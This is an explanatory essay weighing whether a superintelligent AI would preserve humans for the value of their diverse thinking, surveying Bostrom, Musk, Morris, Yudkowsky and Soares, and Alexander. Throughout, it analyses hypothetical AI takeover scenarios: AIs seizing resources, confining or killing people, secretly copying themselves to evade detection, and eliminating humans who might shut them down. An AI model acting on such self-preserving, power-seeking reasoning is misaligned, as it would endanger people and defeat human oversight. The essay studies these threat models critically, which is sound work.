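# Whether the diversity and inefficiency of human thought would be useful to a future AI civilisation

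## What the question means

People think differently, and much of their thinking looks wasteful. Two people with the same problem will often know different things about it, picture it differently and disagree about what would count as solving it. Each will probably work slowly, repeat what somebody else has already done, and hold on to a mistaken idea for longer than the evidence warrants. As AI systems take over more research, planning and administration, some writers have asked whether a society run mostly by such systems would lose anything if this variety disappeared. Some think it would lose a good deal, and that a capable AI would therefore have reason to keep people around. Others reply that the AI could get the same benefit from minds it designed itself, or that it might find people useful and still treat them badly.

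### The terms

*Cognitive diversity* means differences between minds in what they know, how they represent a problem, how they search for answers and what they count as a good one. Suppose a town asks a bus driver and an accountant to improve its bus service. The driver knows which stops flood in winter and thinks of the service as a map, while the accountant knows which routes lose money and thinks of it as a table of fares. The driver would move a stop and see what happened, but the accountant would redraw the whole timetable. They may also disagree about which network is best, because the accountant may want the cheapest one and the driver may want one that gets a night nurse home, and these are probably not the same.

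The social scientist Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, defined two of these differences more exactly. A *perspective* is a way of representing the set of possible solutions, and it determines which solutions lie next to each other. His example is a cook with a bland soup who reaches for the cumin, notices the curry beside it and uses that instead. If the jars had been arranged by colour, the cook might have tried cinnamon. A *heuristic* is a method of search. One engineer might speed up an assembly line by splitting tasks into smaller ones, another by changing their order. People with different perspectives or heuristics test different solutions, which raises the chance that one of them finds an improvement. Page does not claim that every difference helps. Someone who wants to save fuel will learn from a colleague who thinks about the weight of a car's parts, but probably not from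 one who thinks about their colour. Page also distinguishes cognitive diversity from differences of race, gender or age, although the two often go together because people's lives shape how they think.

Diversity is a property of groups, not individuals. Baum and Owe (2022), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, start from a three-part definition: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the members are spread across them) and disparity (how much the categories differ). A research field with five schools of thought has more variety than a field with two. But if 95 of every 100 researchers belong to one school, the balance is poor, and if the schools disagree only about notation, the disparity is slight. A society could therefore have very many thinkers, human or artificial, and still have little diversity.

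*Apparent inefficiency* is a feature of thought that looks like waste or error on a given task, whether or not it is useful. A shopkeeper who counts the till twice takes twice as long, and on most nights the second count changes nothing, but it can catch a mistake in the first. The brain may work in a similar way. Bostrom (1998) noted in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that large pools of neurons often have to fire together to carry a signal, which looks wasteful, but the signal might otherwise be lost in noise.

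Even plain inconsistency can be harmless. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of a dry day also at 60%. They would pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, spending £1.20 to collect £1 whatever the weather. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that sure losses of this kind give no general reason to make one's beliefs consistent. People who are never offered such a combination of bets lose little by their inconsistency, and they save mental effort. Other inefficiencies have no such benefit, and telling the two kinds apart requires looking at the particular task.

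An *AI civilisation* is a society in which AI systems do most of the thinking and make most of the decisions, with or without humans in it. In a town, for example, AI systems might diagnose the patients, decide the court cases and set the budget, and the residents would live with the results. The definition leaves open how much the AI systems differ from one another. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe one possible society of very many near-identical copies that continuously share what they learn, and another of highly diverse specialists and generalists that organise themselves through something like a market. They think it is unclear what form such societies would take. All else being equal, the society of copies would gain more from human variety.

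A *superintelligence* is an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. It would outperform the best accountant, chemist and diplomat at their whole jobs by about as much as a pocket calculator outperforms an accountant at arithmetic. Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. Bostrom's 1998 definition compared it with individual human brains, and he did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because they do many things worse than one person does, such as holding a conversation. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. Their system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

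The difference between these standards matters because a machine could outthink every individual and still do worse than a field of thousands of people trying different things. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, on which an AI counts as superintelligent only if adding a large group of humans to it leaves its performance virtually unchanged. Adopting that definition would mean deciding in advance that human thought adds little or nothing to the AI's general capability. They choose not to use it, and point out that such a system would still need humans to get results that humans find worthwhile.

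### Valuable as a means, and to whom

Philosophers say that something has *instrumental value* if it helps to bring about something else, and *intrinsic value* if it is worth having "for its own sake", one of the traditional phrases listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. One thing can have both kinds of value. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* gives the example of a person who values owning a dog both in itself and for the company. For Baum and Owe, a varied set of tools is a clear case of diversity with instrumental value, because complex jobs call for different tools. The argument from usefulness is meant for an AI that does not value human diversity for its own sake, since one that did would already have a reason to preserve it.

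Instrumental value is always value for somebody's purposes. Bostrom gives the example of the mechanical loom, which raised the output of cloth but which handloom weavers had good reason to oppose because it threatened to make their skill worthless. The same applies to ways of thinking. Suppose an official will not sign an AI system's plan for a new reservoir until she understands it. She is a safeguard for the people living downstream. For a mixed society of people and AI systems with broadly shared aims, she is a delay, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often the plans contain errors. She is an obstacle to an AI with goals the residents would reject, and more of one the better she does her job. Evidence that human diversity is good for humans, or for a mixed society, therefore does not show that an AI with its own goals would want it.

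### Four claims

The statement that human cognitive diversity would be useful to an AI civilisation runs together four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Diversity of thought is useful.
2. Human diversity in particular is useful.
3. Human diversity is useful enough to repay its cost to a more capable system.
4. That system would therefore keep humans free and well.

"Useful" can mean two things here. Page distinguishes diversity as insurance, where somebody in the group can handle whatever situation arises, from diversity as a source of solutions that people reach by building on each other's ideas. A society could have plenty of one and still need the other.

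Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose an AI system runs the world's search for new antibiotics, and it finds more drugs by using several search methods side by side than by using the best one alone. Diversity of thought is then useful to it, but human chemists contribute nothing if the AI can generate every method they would have tried. Now suppose instead that once a decade, a chemist with an odd hunch finds a drug that the AI's own methods had missed. Feeding and housing the chemists takes land and power. If the same land and power could run enough extra computers to find two more drugs in that decade, supporting the chemists would mean finding fewer drugs overall.

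If chemists' hunches were valuable enough, the AI would have a reason to keep some chemists producing them. But it could do that by confining a few thousand chemists in a guarded compound, schooling their children for the same work, and doing without everyone else. The conclusion that people would be free and well requires a further premise, perhaps that chemists have good hunches only when they live as they choose, or that nobody can tell in advance whose hunches will matter.

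### Why the question is about means

The question of usefulness matters largely because a highly intelligent system may not care about people. Bostrom argued in his *orthogonality thesis* that almost every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in principle, a final goal being one that an agent has for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent could apply to counting grains of sand as readily as to curing disease. He allowed for exceptions, such as a very simple mind that might have no room for complicated goals, or an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long. He claimed that these combinations are possible, not that they are all equally easy to build. If he is right, nobody can infer from a system's intelligence alone that it will have scientific curiosity,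 concern for others or any fondness for varied minds.

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same means, because those means serve a wide range of final goals. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it continues to exist, if nobody alters its goal, if it becomes more intelligent, and if it has more matter and energy to turn into computers. Humans could help or hinder such an AI. Bostrom expected agents to value many kinds of information as a means, and people who think differently might supply some. But people also use resources and may get in the way, and he observed in a footnote that they "certainly constitute physical resources" themselves. He warned against relying on instrumental value for safety, since an AI that cooperated with people to get more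 digits of pi would turn on them once it expected to get more by destroying them.

Both theses have critics. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the first, arguing that intelligence evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns already depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect intelligence and values to be linked in animals, and perhaps in AI systems that learn from human writing. It is a weaker objection to a claim about which minds are possible, and it does not show that an AI's values would favour people.

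Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the second thesis that something can help agents reach their goals without the agents pursuing it, let alone pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He is arguing against predictions of disaster, but his objection applies equally to the hopeful prediction. Human variety might help an AI with some of its goals, and the AI might still let that variety disappear because other goals mattered more.

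Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to make the idea of convergence precise. To represent ignorance of an agent's final goals, he treated them as drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over any other. He called a means convergent if an agent with such goals would more likely than not pursue it. He found "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is such a means. He also proved that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, which limits how much anyone can predict. He argued that the prediction that agents will pursue power is firmer for those with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

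### While AI depends on people, and afterwards

AI systems do not have that kind of power while they need people to make their chips, run their power stations and repair their machines. This period is the *transition*. A *mature AI civilisation* is one that no longer depends on human labour, whether or not any humans still live in it. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed this dividing line as a milestone for AI progress, reached when an AI population could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thought it plausible within five to ten years. In an interview in Asterisk magazine, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she called it more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee, interviewed with her, thought that timeline unlikely.

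Cotra also suggested weaker milestones, such as how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs, and whether those people need expertise or could simply go where the AI directs them. The need for expertise bears directly on diversity. An AI that needs workers has a strong reason to keep them alive and fit for work, but that reason may have nothing to do with how they think. A workforce of people who all thought alike and followed instructions might serve it better. So AI systems' current dependence on people is weak evidence that they would later have a use for human variety. A mature AI civilisation could equally need no human labour and still gain from human ideas.

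Writers take three positions on the mature case. Some argue that a capable AI would want to keep human minds because their variety, including their inefficiencies, would help it discover things and survive its own mistakes. Defenders of the *substitution argument* reply that a superintelligence could get whatever useful diversity humans supply from minds it designed, using fewer resources. A third group rejects the terms of that dispute, arguing that a civilisation is not a single optimisation problem and that there is no one objective function (the measure an optimising system tries to maximise) by which to value human thought.

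## The view that a capable AI would want to keep human minds

This view has no standard statement. The arguments for it come from an unreviewed preprint, a few interviews with Elon Musk, and some online essays and comments that drew little response. Some proponents think an AI would keep people for what it could learn from them, and others think it would want them as a backup in case its own systems failed. Most discuss humanity as a whole and say little about the differences between people, so even if they are right, an AI might have no reason to preserve those differences.

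### People as a source of new information

The most detailed argument from learning appeared in a short online essay whose author called it speculative and asked for criticism, but only one other person commented. It starts from the idea that learning is a kind of compression. Ten years of high tides at one harbour make a table of about 7,000 entries. Someone who has worked out how the Moon, the Sun and the coastline move the water can rebuild that table fairly accurately from a few dozen numbers. In the same way, training compresses a large part of the internet into a language model's internal settings, and the model reverses the process when it writes. The author treats intelligence as a measure of how well a mind compresses the world. Better compression gives more accurate beliefs, which help with almost any goal, so the author expects every superintelligence to want to compress better.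 This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence applied to learning.

A superintelligence would then need something to compress, and the author argues that it could not make this material itself. In *self-play*, a system learns from games or problems it sets itself. A chess program that plays against itself produces millions of new games, but in the author's view it only works out the implications of what it already knows. To learn anything new about the world, a system would have to observe it, much as people learned more once they stopped relying on abstract reasoning alone.

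Part of this claim can be stated exactly. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that prints some data x. If a program p prints x without outside input, then K(x) ≤ |p| + c, where |p| is the length of p and c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The program is a description of everything it prints, so running it for longer cannot produce data more complex than that limit. Random numbers would raise the complexity but give the system no information about the world.

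However, having a short description of something doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from it. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, but nobody can find the billionth digit just by reading them. The rules of chess fit on a page, but programs have learned a great deal from self-play that nobody could see by reading the rules. So a system can learn from data it generates, but it can't learn facts that its rules and past data leave open, such as which fish live in a lake it has never surveyed.

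The author then argues that good sources of outside data are scarce. Most of the universe is empty, and stars and gas planets are fairly simple. Life on Earth and human civilisation are the largest known deposit of complexity, which the author compares to the silver mine of Potosí in Bolivia. This comparison is less comforting than the author may have intended, because the Spanish worked Potosí with forced labour. On this account, human variety matters because if every village farmed, traded and quarrelled in the same way, a description of one would cover nearly all the others. Duplication that merely repeats earlier work would therefore be worth very little.

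Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips might have a use for data about human minds. It might one day meet a rival, also spreading through space, that cared only about making screwdrivers. It could not know in advance which patterns in human behaviour would help it win, though the way human alliances break up might be relevant. Destroying humanity would destroy data that it might need. On the author's account, the AI's own survival would matter more, so it would make itself safe from people first and think about preserving them afterwards.

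The last step of the argument is that the AI would avoid interfering with people, because their behaviour would then partly reflect the interference and the AI would learn less by observing them. The author therefore imagines an AI that copies itself across the internet, keeps quiet and leaves Earth to build elsewhere, while part of it stays behind to watch. People might never find out. As evidence that advanced civilisations come to value complexity, the author cites the environmental movement, the protection of isolated Nicobar islanders from outside contact and the sterilisation of Mars probes. These examples are weak evidence about AI, because people have moral and sentimental reasons for conservation that the AI in this argument lacks.

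The other commenter asked how likely it was that a flourishing society of happy humans would generate more novelty than any other arrangement of matter. The commenter suggested that an AI might do better with people forced to be creative, a more compliant species of its own design, or a carefully built chaotic mechanism. The author replied that interference contaminates the data, just as one language model picks up biases from text that another has written. The author added that unsimulated complexity seemed more valuable for learning.

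This is a fair answer to the suggestion of forced labour. It is less effective against the chaotic mechanism, which would be a physical object rather than a simulation, although such a mechanism would reveal little about how societies behave. The reply also has the unwelcome consequence that an observer who wants undisturbed data has no reason to stop a famine and some reason to let it continue.

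An older and more specific argument, from online discussion of AI risk, is that an AI could study humans to predict what aliens might be like. If it expands into space, it may meet other species, or the machines they built. Humans are its only example of an evolved species with advanced technology, so they are its best clue to what the others might be like. Participants in the discussion argued that an AI might model aliens well enough without keeping any living humans. But they also pointed out that people use only a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, and that the AI might see a small chance that no model would ever quite match the original. On the other hand, killing people while the AI was still new might slightly reduce the chance that somebody stopped it, and this benefit could outweigh the benefit of keeping them to study.

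Human diversity would help such an AI distinguish what all people share from what varies between societies. But the AI could not learn from it which of the shared features other species would also have, because all humans have the same evolutionary history.

Musk wants to build an AI that takes an interest in people, though he does not claim that every AI would. Describing the aims of his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) reported his view that people are probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together. The essayist Scott Alexander soon disputed the claim. Shin pointed out that an AI interested in people need not be kind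 to them, and recalled a short story in which a supercomputer destroys humanity but spares five people to torture them.

Musk gave a fuller account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said an AI that wants to understand the universe must be curious about everything in it, including where humanity will go. He also argued that eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a very small number of extra, identical robots, and the AI would lose "the information associated with humanity". When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, said that humans are not helping chimpanzees to expand, Musk answered that humans could have exterminated them but have set aside protected areas for them. He thought an AI with the right values would go further and want human civilisation to grow.

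Patel doubted that humans were the most interesting collection of atoms available, and Musk replied that they were more interesting than rocks. Patel also noted that Soviet and Nazi scientists had made discoveries in physics, so a mind can pursue scientific truth without having good values. Musk conceded that his proposal offered only probabilities, but thought it was better to try than not.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Musk was wrong to compare humans with rocks, because humans would have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could make with the same resources. He added that if identical robots are dull, the AI can build varied ones, and that if it only wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest way to settle the question is to make sure humanity goes nowhere. These objections to the comparison seem right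 to me, but they don't answer Musk's argument about the resources needed to keep humans.

### Knowledge an AI cannot check

Andréa Morris (2025), a graduate student and science journalist, argues in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* that an AI would be rash to get rid of human experience, because it could not tell from outside what that experience contributes to human knowledge. This argument does not depend on the AI finding people interesting. The framework is one person's proposal, and Morris acknowledges that it is speculative.

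Morris starts from the theory that all thinking systems need to keep existing, keep learning and direct themselves. She thinks people expect any intelligent being to fight for what it needs because animals have to eat other living things. Most plants make their own food and compete less fiercely. She argues that an AI with its own energy supply would resemble plants in this respect, and would have little reason to attack people unless they threatened it. The analogy is not very reassuring, because trees compete for light, as Morris recognises, and a solar-powered AI would need land for its panels.

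Her main argument does not depend on the analogy. She borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a scientist called Mary has learned every physical fact about colour inside a black-and-white room. When Mary goes out and sees a blue sky, she seems to learn something new. Morris infers that experience is a kind of knowledge, and that nobody yet knows how to put it into a machine, though she does not say that this is impossible. She accepts that an AI might have experiences of its own, but argues that it could not check whether they gave it the same insights as human ones. She does not claim that human thought is brilliant by a superintelligence's standards.

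Among the writers who hold this view, Morris comes closest to defending inefficiency itself. She thinks that people constantly create new concepts because language transmits the old ones so badly. For example, a baker might tell an apprentice to knead the dough until it feels like an earlobe. The apprentice has to work out what that means with different hands and different memories, and ends up with a slightly different idea of good dough. AI systems can pass on perfect copies, so they lose this source of novelty. But many of the new concepts will be misunderstandings, and Morris doesn't measure how many are useful.

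Morris argues that an AI should preserve people when it cannot tell what it would lose without them and could never get it back. Suppose p is the chance that human experience yields something the AI could get in no other way, V is what that would be worth to the AI, and C is the value to the AI of the resources needed to keep people. On a simple calculation, the AI should keep them if p × V is greater than C. Not knowing p or V does not make their product large. The AI would be equally ignorant about what it might learn from many species of beetle, and about what it might discover if it used the same resources for something else. Morris's argument is stronger on irreversibility, since an AI that keeps people can change its mind later and so retains what economists call option value.

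It is also unclear how an AI would benefit from experience it could not observe. It would see only what people said, made and did, and it could judge those by their results. Morris might reply that an AI could depend on what people produce without knowing how their experience contributes to it, and that it would then be unwise to interfere with their minds.

She goes further than the others in defending freedom. She argues that extracting knowledge by force would damage the conditions in which people produce it, and that merging human minds completely with the AI would destroy their separate points of view. An AI would therefore want people to remain autonomous. Patel's example of Soviet physicists suggests that this claim is too strong, because some people do excellent work in societies that allow them little freedom. Morris also makes an exception for humans who threaten the AI's existence,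 learning or self-direction, and a large, varied population that governed itself would probably include some people who did.

### People as a backup

An AI might also keep people to repair it after a disaster. *Living with AGI* (funnyfranco, 2025), a forum essay signed A. Nobody, describes a severe solar flare or a worldwide malfunction that disables computers and robots but leaves people largely unharmed. People can improvise in unplanned situations, and they heal and learn without a technician. If they depended on the AI for food and comfort, they would also have a strong motive to get it working again. A. Nobody did not think the scenario likely, and conceded that a superintelligence could almost certainly design systems to do the same job, so people would at best be an extra layer of protection.

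The caretakers would not live freely, either. Every additional person would use resources and might rebel, so the AI would keep as few as it could, control their births and raise them never to imagine another way of life. It would try to make them happy, because contented caretakers are more reliable. Too much control could make them useless in an emergency, as A. Nobody recognised, and the essay advises against engineering their genes for obedience for the same reason. When a commenter proposed several separate groups with different degrees of freedom, so that one failure or uprising would not affect all of them, A. Nobody agreed that this would improve the plan. Diversity is most useful in this version, but the AI would still need only a few small groups.

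Musk's latest statement is close to this idea. Tablet magazine published an interview with him on 1 December 2026, and the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 published an edited translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In the translation, he says that nobody can yet be sure how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans are adaptable and resilient, at least on Earth, so humans should remain as its last safety backstop. An English account, Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), instead describes humans as a possible safeguard against a hostile superintelligence.

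The difference between the two readings matters because an AI has a reason to keep people if they are its backup, while a hostile AI has a reason to remove them if they are a safeguard against it. According to 虎嗅网, Musk's favourite future is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent AIs are people's friendly guardians. He does not say that those AIs would look after people because they needed a backup.

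### The combined argument

None of these writers states the whole argument, and some would reject parts of it. Its conclusion, that an AI would keep a varied human population free and well, requires something like the following premises. Those marked "open to evidence" depend partly on facts that researchers can already investigate.

1. Whatever its final goal, a capable AI will go on wanting new information, or protection against failures that it cannot foresee.
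2. It cannot supply all of this itself, because the data it generates teach it too little or because its parts think and fail alike. (Open to evidence.)
3. Living people can supply some of what is missing. (Open to evidence.)
4. They can do so because they think differently from the AI and from one another, and partly because they are slow, stubborn or prone to misunderstanding. (Open to evidence.)
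5. Neither records of people nor minds designed by the AI would do the job as well for the same cost. (Open to evidence for present systems only.)
6. The benefit to the AI is greater than the cost of keeping people, including the risk that they will interfere with it.
7. The AI gets more from people who are free and well than from people whom it confines, conditions or leaves to suffer. (Open to evidence, since historians and psychologists can study how coercion affects human work.)

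Musk does not need the first premise, because he would train the AI to have curiosity as one of its goals, but he has to assume that the training works. A. Nobody grants that an AI could probably design a replacement for its caretakers, and expects the AI to control them closely until then. The essay on compression argues that the AI has a reason to leave people alone, but not that it has a reason to keep them well. Thorstad's objection about competing goals would apply even if every premise were true.

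How much an AI would give up by keeping people would depend heavily on when it made the decision. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system would lose very little by leaving the planet to humans. An AI still confined to Earth would share land and power stations with people who might try to switch it off.

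## The view that an AI could make better diversity than humans offer

According to the substitution argument, a superintelligence might well need varied minds, but it could build them itself and so would have no reason to keep people. Breweries, similarly, once bought ice that workers had cut from frozen lakes. They still need cold cellars, but refrigerators now cool them, so breweries no longer need ice cutters.

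Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's thesis is that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

### People as an inefficient solution

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that happy, healthy, free people "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". If a superintelligence were building a power plant or designing an experiment, people would only slow it down. They see early signs of this in chess and medical diagnosis, where humans can make an AI's results worse by joining in. They argue that even if a superintelligence would benefit from a range of perspectives, it could get them by designing many kinds of AI mind, which could differ from one another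 far more than people do and use much less energy.

They conclude that an AI would keep humanity only if people were the best way to satisfy some preference it had, and that for almost any preference they would not be. Requiring people to be the best is slightly too strict. A hospital with nine excellent surgeons may gain more from hiring a mediocre anaesthetist than from hiring a tenth surgeon. Similarly, people could be worth keeping without being better than designed minds, provided that the AI gained more from giving them the next acre or kilowatt than from using it in any other way. This condition is still demanding, because the other uses include supporting kinds of mind that the AI has not yet built.

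The argument also depends on what the AI cares about. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares pair the point about efficiency with the claim that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. If it did care a little, it might keep them even if they used more resources than they returned, as a farmer might keep an old sheepdog that can no longer work.

### Starting from the outcome one likes

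Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that optimists start with a pleasant outcome, such as a world in which AIs keep people around, and then look for a reason an AI might want it, instead of asking what an AI would want and how it could get more of it efficiently. They say optimists put all their ingenuity into stories with that ending and ignore the much larger number in which the AI does something else.

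The backup argument depends heavily on where the reasoning starts. Someone who asks what an AI might use living humans for will soon think of repairs after a solar flare, but someone who asks how an AI could survive a flare will probably think of shielded computers, spare parts in a mine and a second site on another planet. People might also be on that list, but they would have to compete with the other options.

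However, the charge is not enough to refute any particular argument. A person can find a sound argument while hoping for its conclusion, and Morris's point about irreversible loss is equally strong whatever her motives were. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI builds a flourishing human civilisation in only a small fraction of possible scenarios. But counting scenarios gives a probability only if we know how likely each one is. Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, and training on human writing might make some goals much more likely than others. The count does show that a good outcome needs a specific cause, and if the AI did not care about people, that cause would have to be their usefulness.

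### Alexander's objections to a curious AI

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander raised separate objections to Musk's proposal for a maximally curious AI that would find humanity too interesting to destroy. He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He also suggested that an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or might find both interesting and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group.

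Even an AI that wanted to watch people flourish might lose interest. Alexander pointed out that scientists have occasionally set up colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to other experiments, including timing how long rats would struggle before drowning.

The AI also might not need living people to study. It could dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles and run simulations. If crude simulations were enough for its purposes, they could be as simple as the computer game SimCity, whose residents are little more than preferences about traffic.

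Alexander's remaining objection is that most formal definitions of machine curiosity would probably give their highest score to something that people would find very dull. In an example he called exaggerated, an AI seeks out data with the highest K(x), the measure of complexity from the compression argument. This AI would prefer noise to people. Almost every long string of random digits scores close to the maximum for its length, while a record of human life scores lower because it has patterns that a program can compress.

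A developer could avoid the problem with noise by rewarding the AI for *improving* its predictions, since nobody gets better at predicting random digits. But this would make the problem of boredom worse, because the reward for studying people would shrink as the AI came to understand them and would stop when it had nothing left to learn.

Alexander also doubted that anyone could reliably give an AI the kind of curiosity they wanted it to have. Developers reward behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons might seem to have the right kind of curiosity but actually want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children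 would complicate what it was studying. Alexander admitted that much of this was overdramatic. He thought understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, but could not be the whole safety plan.

Some of these objections also apply to an AI that wants information only as a means to something else. It would stop spending resources on learning about people when more knowledge no longer helped, and it would use simulations if they took fewer resources. But it would not seek out noise, because noise would not help it do anything. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, suggests that a superintelligence would probably be of this sort. Chess programs win without feeling any determination to win, and a superintelligence could likewise investigate the world without anything like fascination. Yudkowsky and Soares,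 like Mowshowitz, expect that an AI that did value fascination could build something more fascinating than people.

### Whether designed minds would differ in useful ways

Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that designed minds could differ from one another more than people do. Human brains grow from similar genes, work at similar speeds and can hold only a few things in mind at once, and a designer could ignore these limits. In Baum and Owe's terms, a population of designed minds could have more disparity. But a difference is useful only if it is relevant to the problem, as Page's example of the car's colour showed.

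Suppose an AI planning a flood barrier for a river town creates a thousand advisers. Some are cautious and others bold, and some think in pictures and others in equations, but all of them rely on the same rainfall records, which begin in 1950. A resident remembers her grandmother's story about an earlier flood, when the river broke through behind the church. The advisers may differ from one another more than the town's residents do, but none of them knows about this flood. The AI could find out by asking about older floods, if it realised that its records were incomplete. Once the resident had told it the story, it would no longer need her for that purpose.

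### Whether designed minds would be cheaper

An AI would save resources by replacing people with designed minds if designing, testing and running those minds took fewer resources than keeping people who would supply the same ideas. People already exist, so the AI would not have to spend resources designing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that designed minds would use much less energy, but give no figures. This isn't obviously true of present hardware. A human body at rest uses about 100 watts, including about 20 for the brain, while a single high-end AI chip can draw several hundred. But people also need farms, houses and transport, and humanity's total use of fuel and electricity is well over 2,000 watts per person. A superintelligence could presumably also design more efficient chips than today's. R would therefore probably be lower than K in a mature AI civilisation.

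Testing an artificial adviser may take more resources than making one. An adviser is most useful when the AI can't predict what it will say, but this also makes it harder to check. If it were both very capable and very different from the AI, it might have different goals and become a rival. People might be safer advisers because they are weaker and the AI would have a long record of how they behave. But the AI could give artificial advisers no power and switch them off after reading their answers. It could do the same with artificial advisers no cleverer than people, so people's weakness gives them only a limited advantage.

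Some economists would object that an AI could gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, both sides can benefit from such a trade. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make five repairs. If the person makes five repairs that the AI would otherwise have made, the AI has time to write five more reports. It can give two of them to the person, who could have written only one in that hour, and keep three.

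*Comparative Advantage and AI*, an online discussion, points out that this argument assumes the two parties will either trade or leave each other alone. The theorem does not rule out that one party could gain more by killing the other and taking its property. If the land that feeds the person could power machines that write ten reports an hour, the AI would gain more by taking the land than by trading. It could also replace the person with a better trading partner.

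### Ideas that would not occur to the designer

The flood advisers example gives the best reply to the substitution argument. The AI could not order an adviser who knew about the old flood, because it did not know there was anything to ask about. Conversable Economist's *A Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things* (2020) quotes a general version of this point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who called it an impossibility theorem. However rigorous or imaginative people are, they cannot list the things that would never occur to them. Schelling was explaining why playing out a conflict as a game can produce insights that analysis cannot.

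A superintelligence would think of far more than any person does, but the theorem would still apply to it. It could deliberately supply any missing perspective, but only if it had noticed that the perspective was missing. People's ways of thinking came from evolution and their own lives, so they could include some that the AI would not have imagined.

Defenders of substitution can answer that a designer doesn't need to know what is missing. Evolution produced eyes without any knowledge of optics, by varying living things at random and keeping what worked. An AI could vary its designs at random too. If a fraction q of random designs have the missing perspective, the chance that at least one of n designs has it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is one in 10,000, the chance is about 95% with 30,000 designs.

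Competition could then keep the resulting population varied. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, describes *frequency-dependent selection*. When one species does very well and becomes common, other species gain by specialising in ways to counter it. The common species' advantage shrinks, species with unrelated strategies do better, and the ecosystem tends towards a balance among many species. Trading programs could behave similarly. If most buy whatever rose yesterday, a rare program that bets against them will make money until too many others copy it.

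This reply refutes the claim that only people could fill a gap the AI did not know about, but it does not show that random variation would fill the gap with a reasonable amount of resources. If the AI varies its advisers' temperaments but gives them all the same rainfall records, q is zero and adding advisers will not help. The AI also needs a way to select among the advisers, and if it decides which answers count as good, it may discard the one adviser that was right for a reason it does not understand. It could instead let the designed minds survive or fail by their own results, as animals do, but then it would have less control over them.

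Evolution on Earth also involved a huge amount of computation. By one rough estimate, animal nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations between the first neurons and the first humans. A computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about three million billion years to match that. But an AI could begin with minds that already worked, perhaps including copies of human ones, and vary those instead of starting again from the first nervous systems.

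The unknown-gap reply also does not show that people have what the AI lacks. An AI that learned from human writing might share many human blind spots. If it would not recognise a good idea from a designed mind, it might not recognise the same idea from a person.

### Advice, data and a fallback

The comparison so far has mostly been about advice. An AI can judge a substitute for human advice by its results, and has no reason to care whether a good antibiotic came from a chemist or a program.

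Data about evolved minds are harder to replace with invention, because a mind that an AI designed is poor evidence of what evolution tends to produce. But the AI could study records of people, simulate them or raise a small number of them. In online discussions of the argument about aliens, one participant thought that a single generation of living humans would provide more than enough data. Another suggested that if AIs usually replace the species that build them, other AIs would be a better guide to what exists elsewhere in the universe. Animals and specially created life forms would also allow experiments that human history does not.

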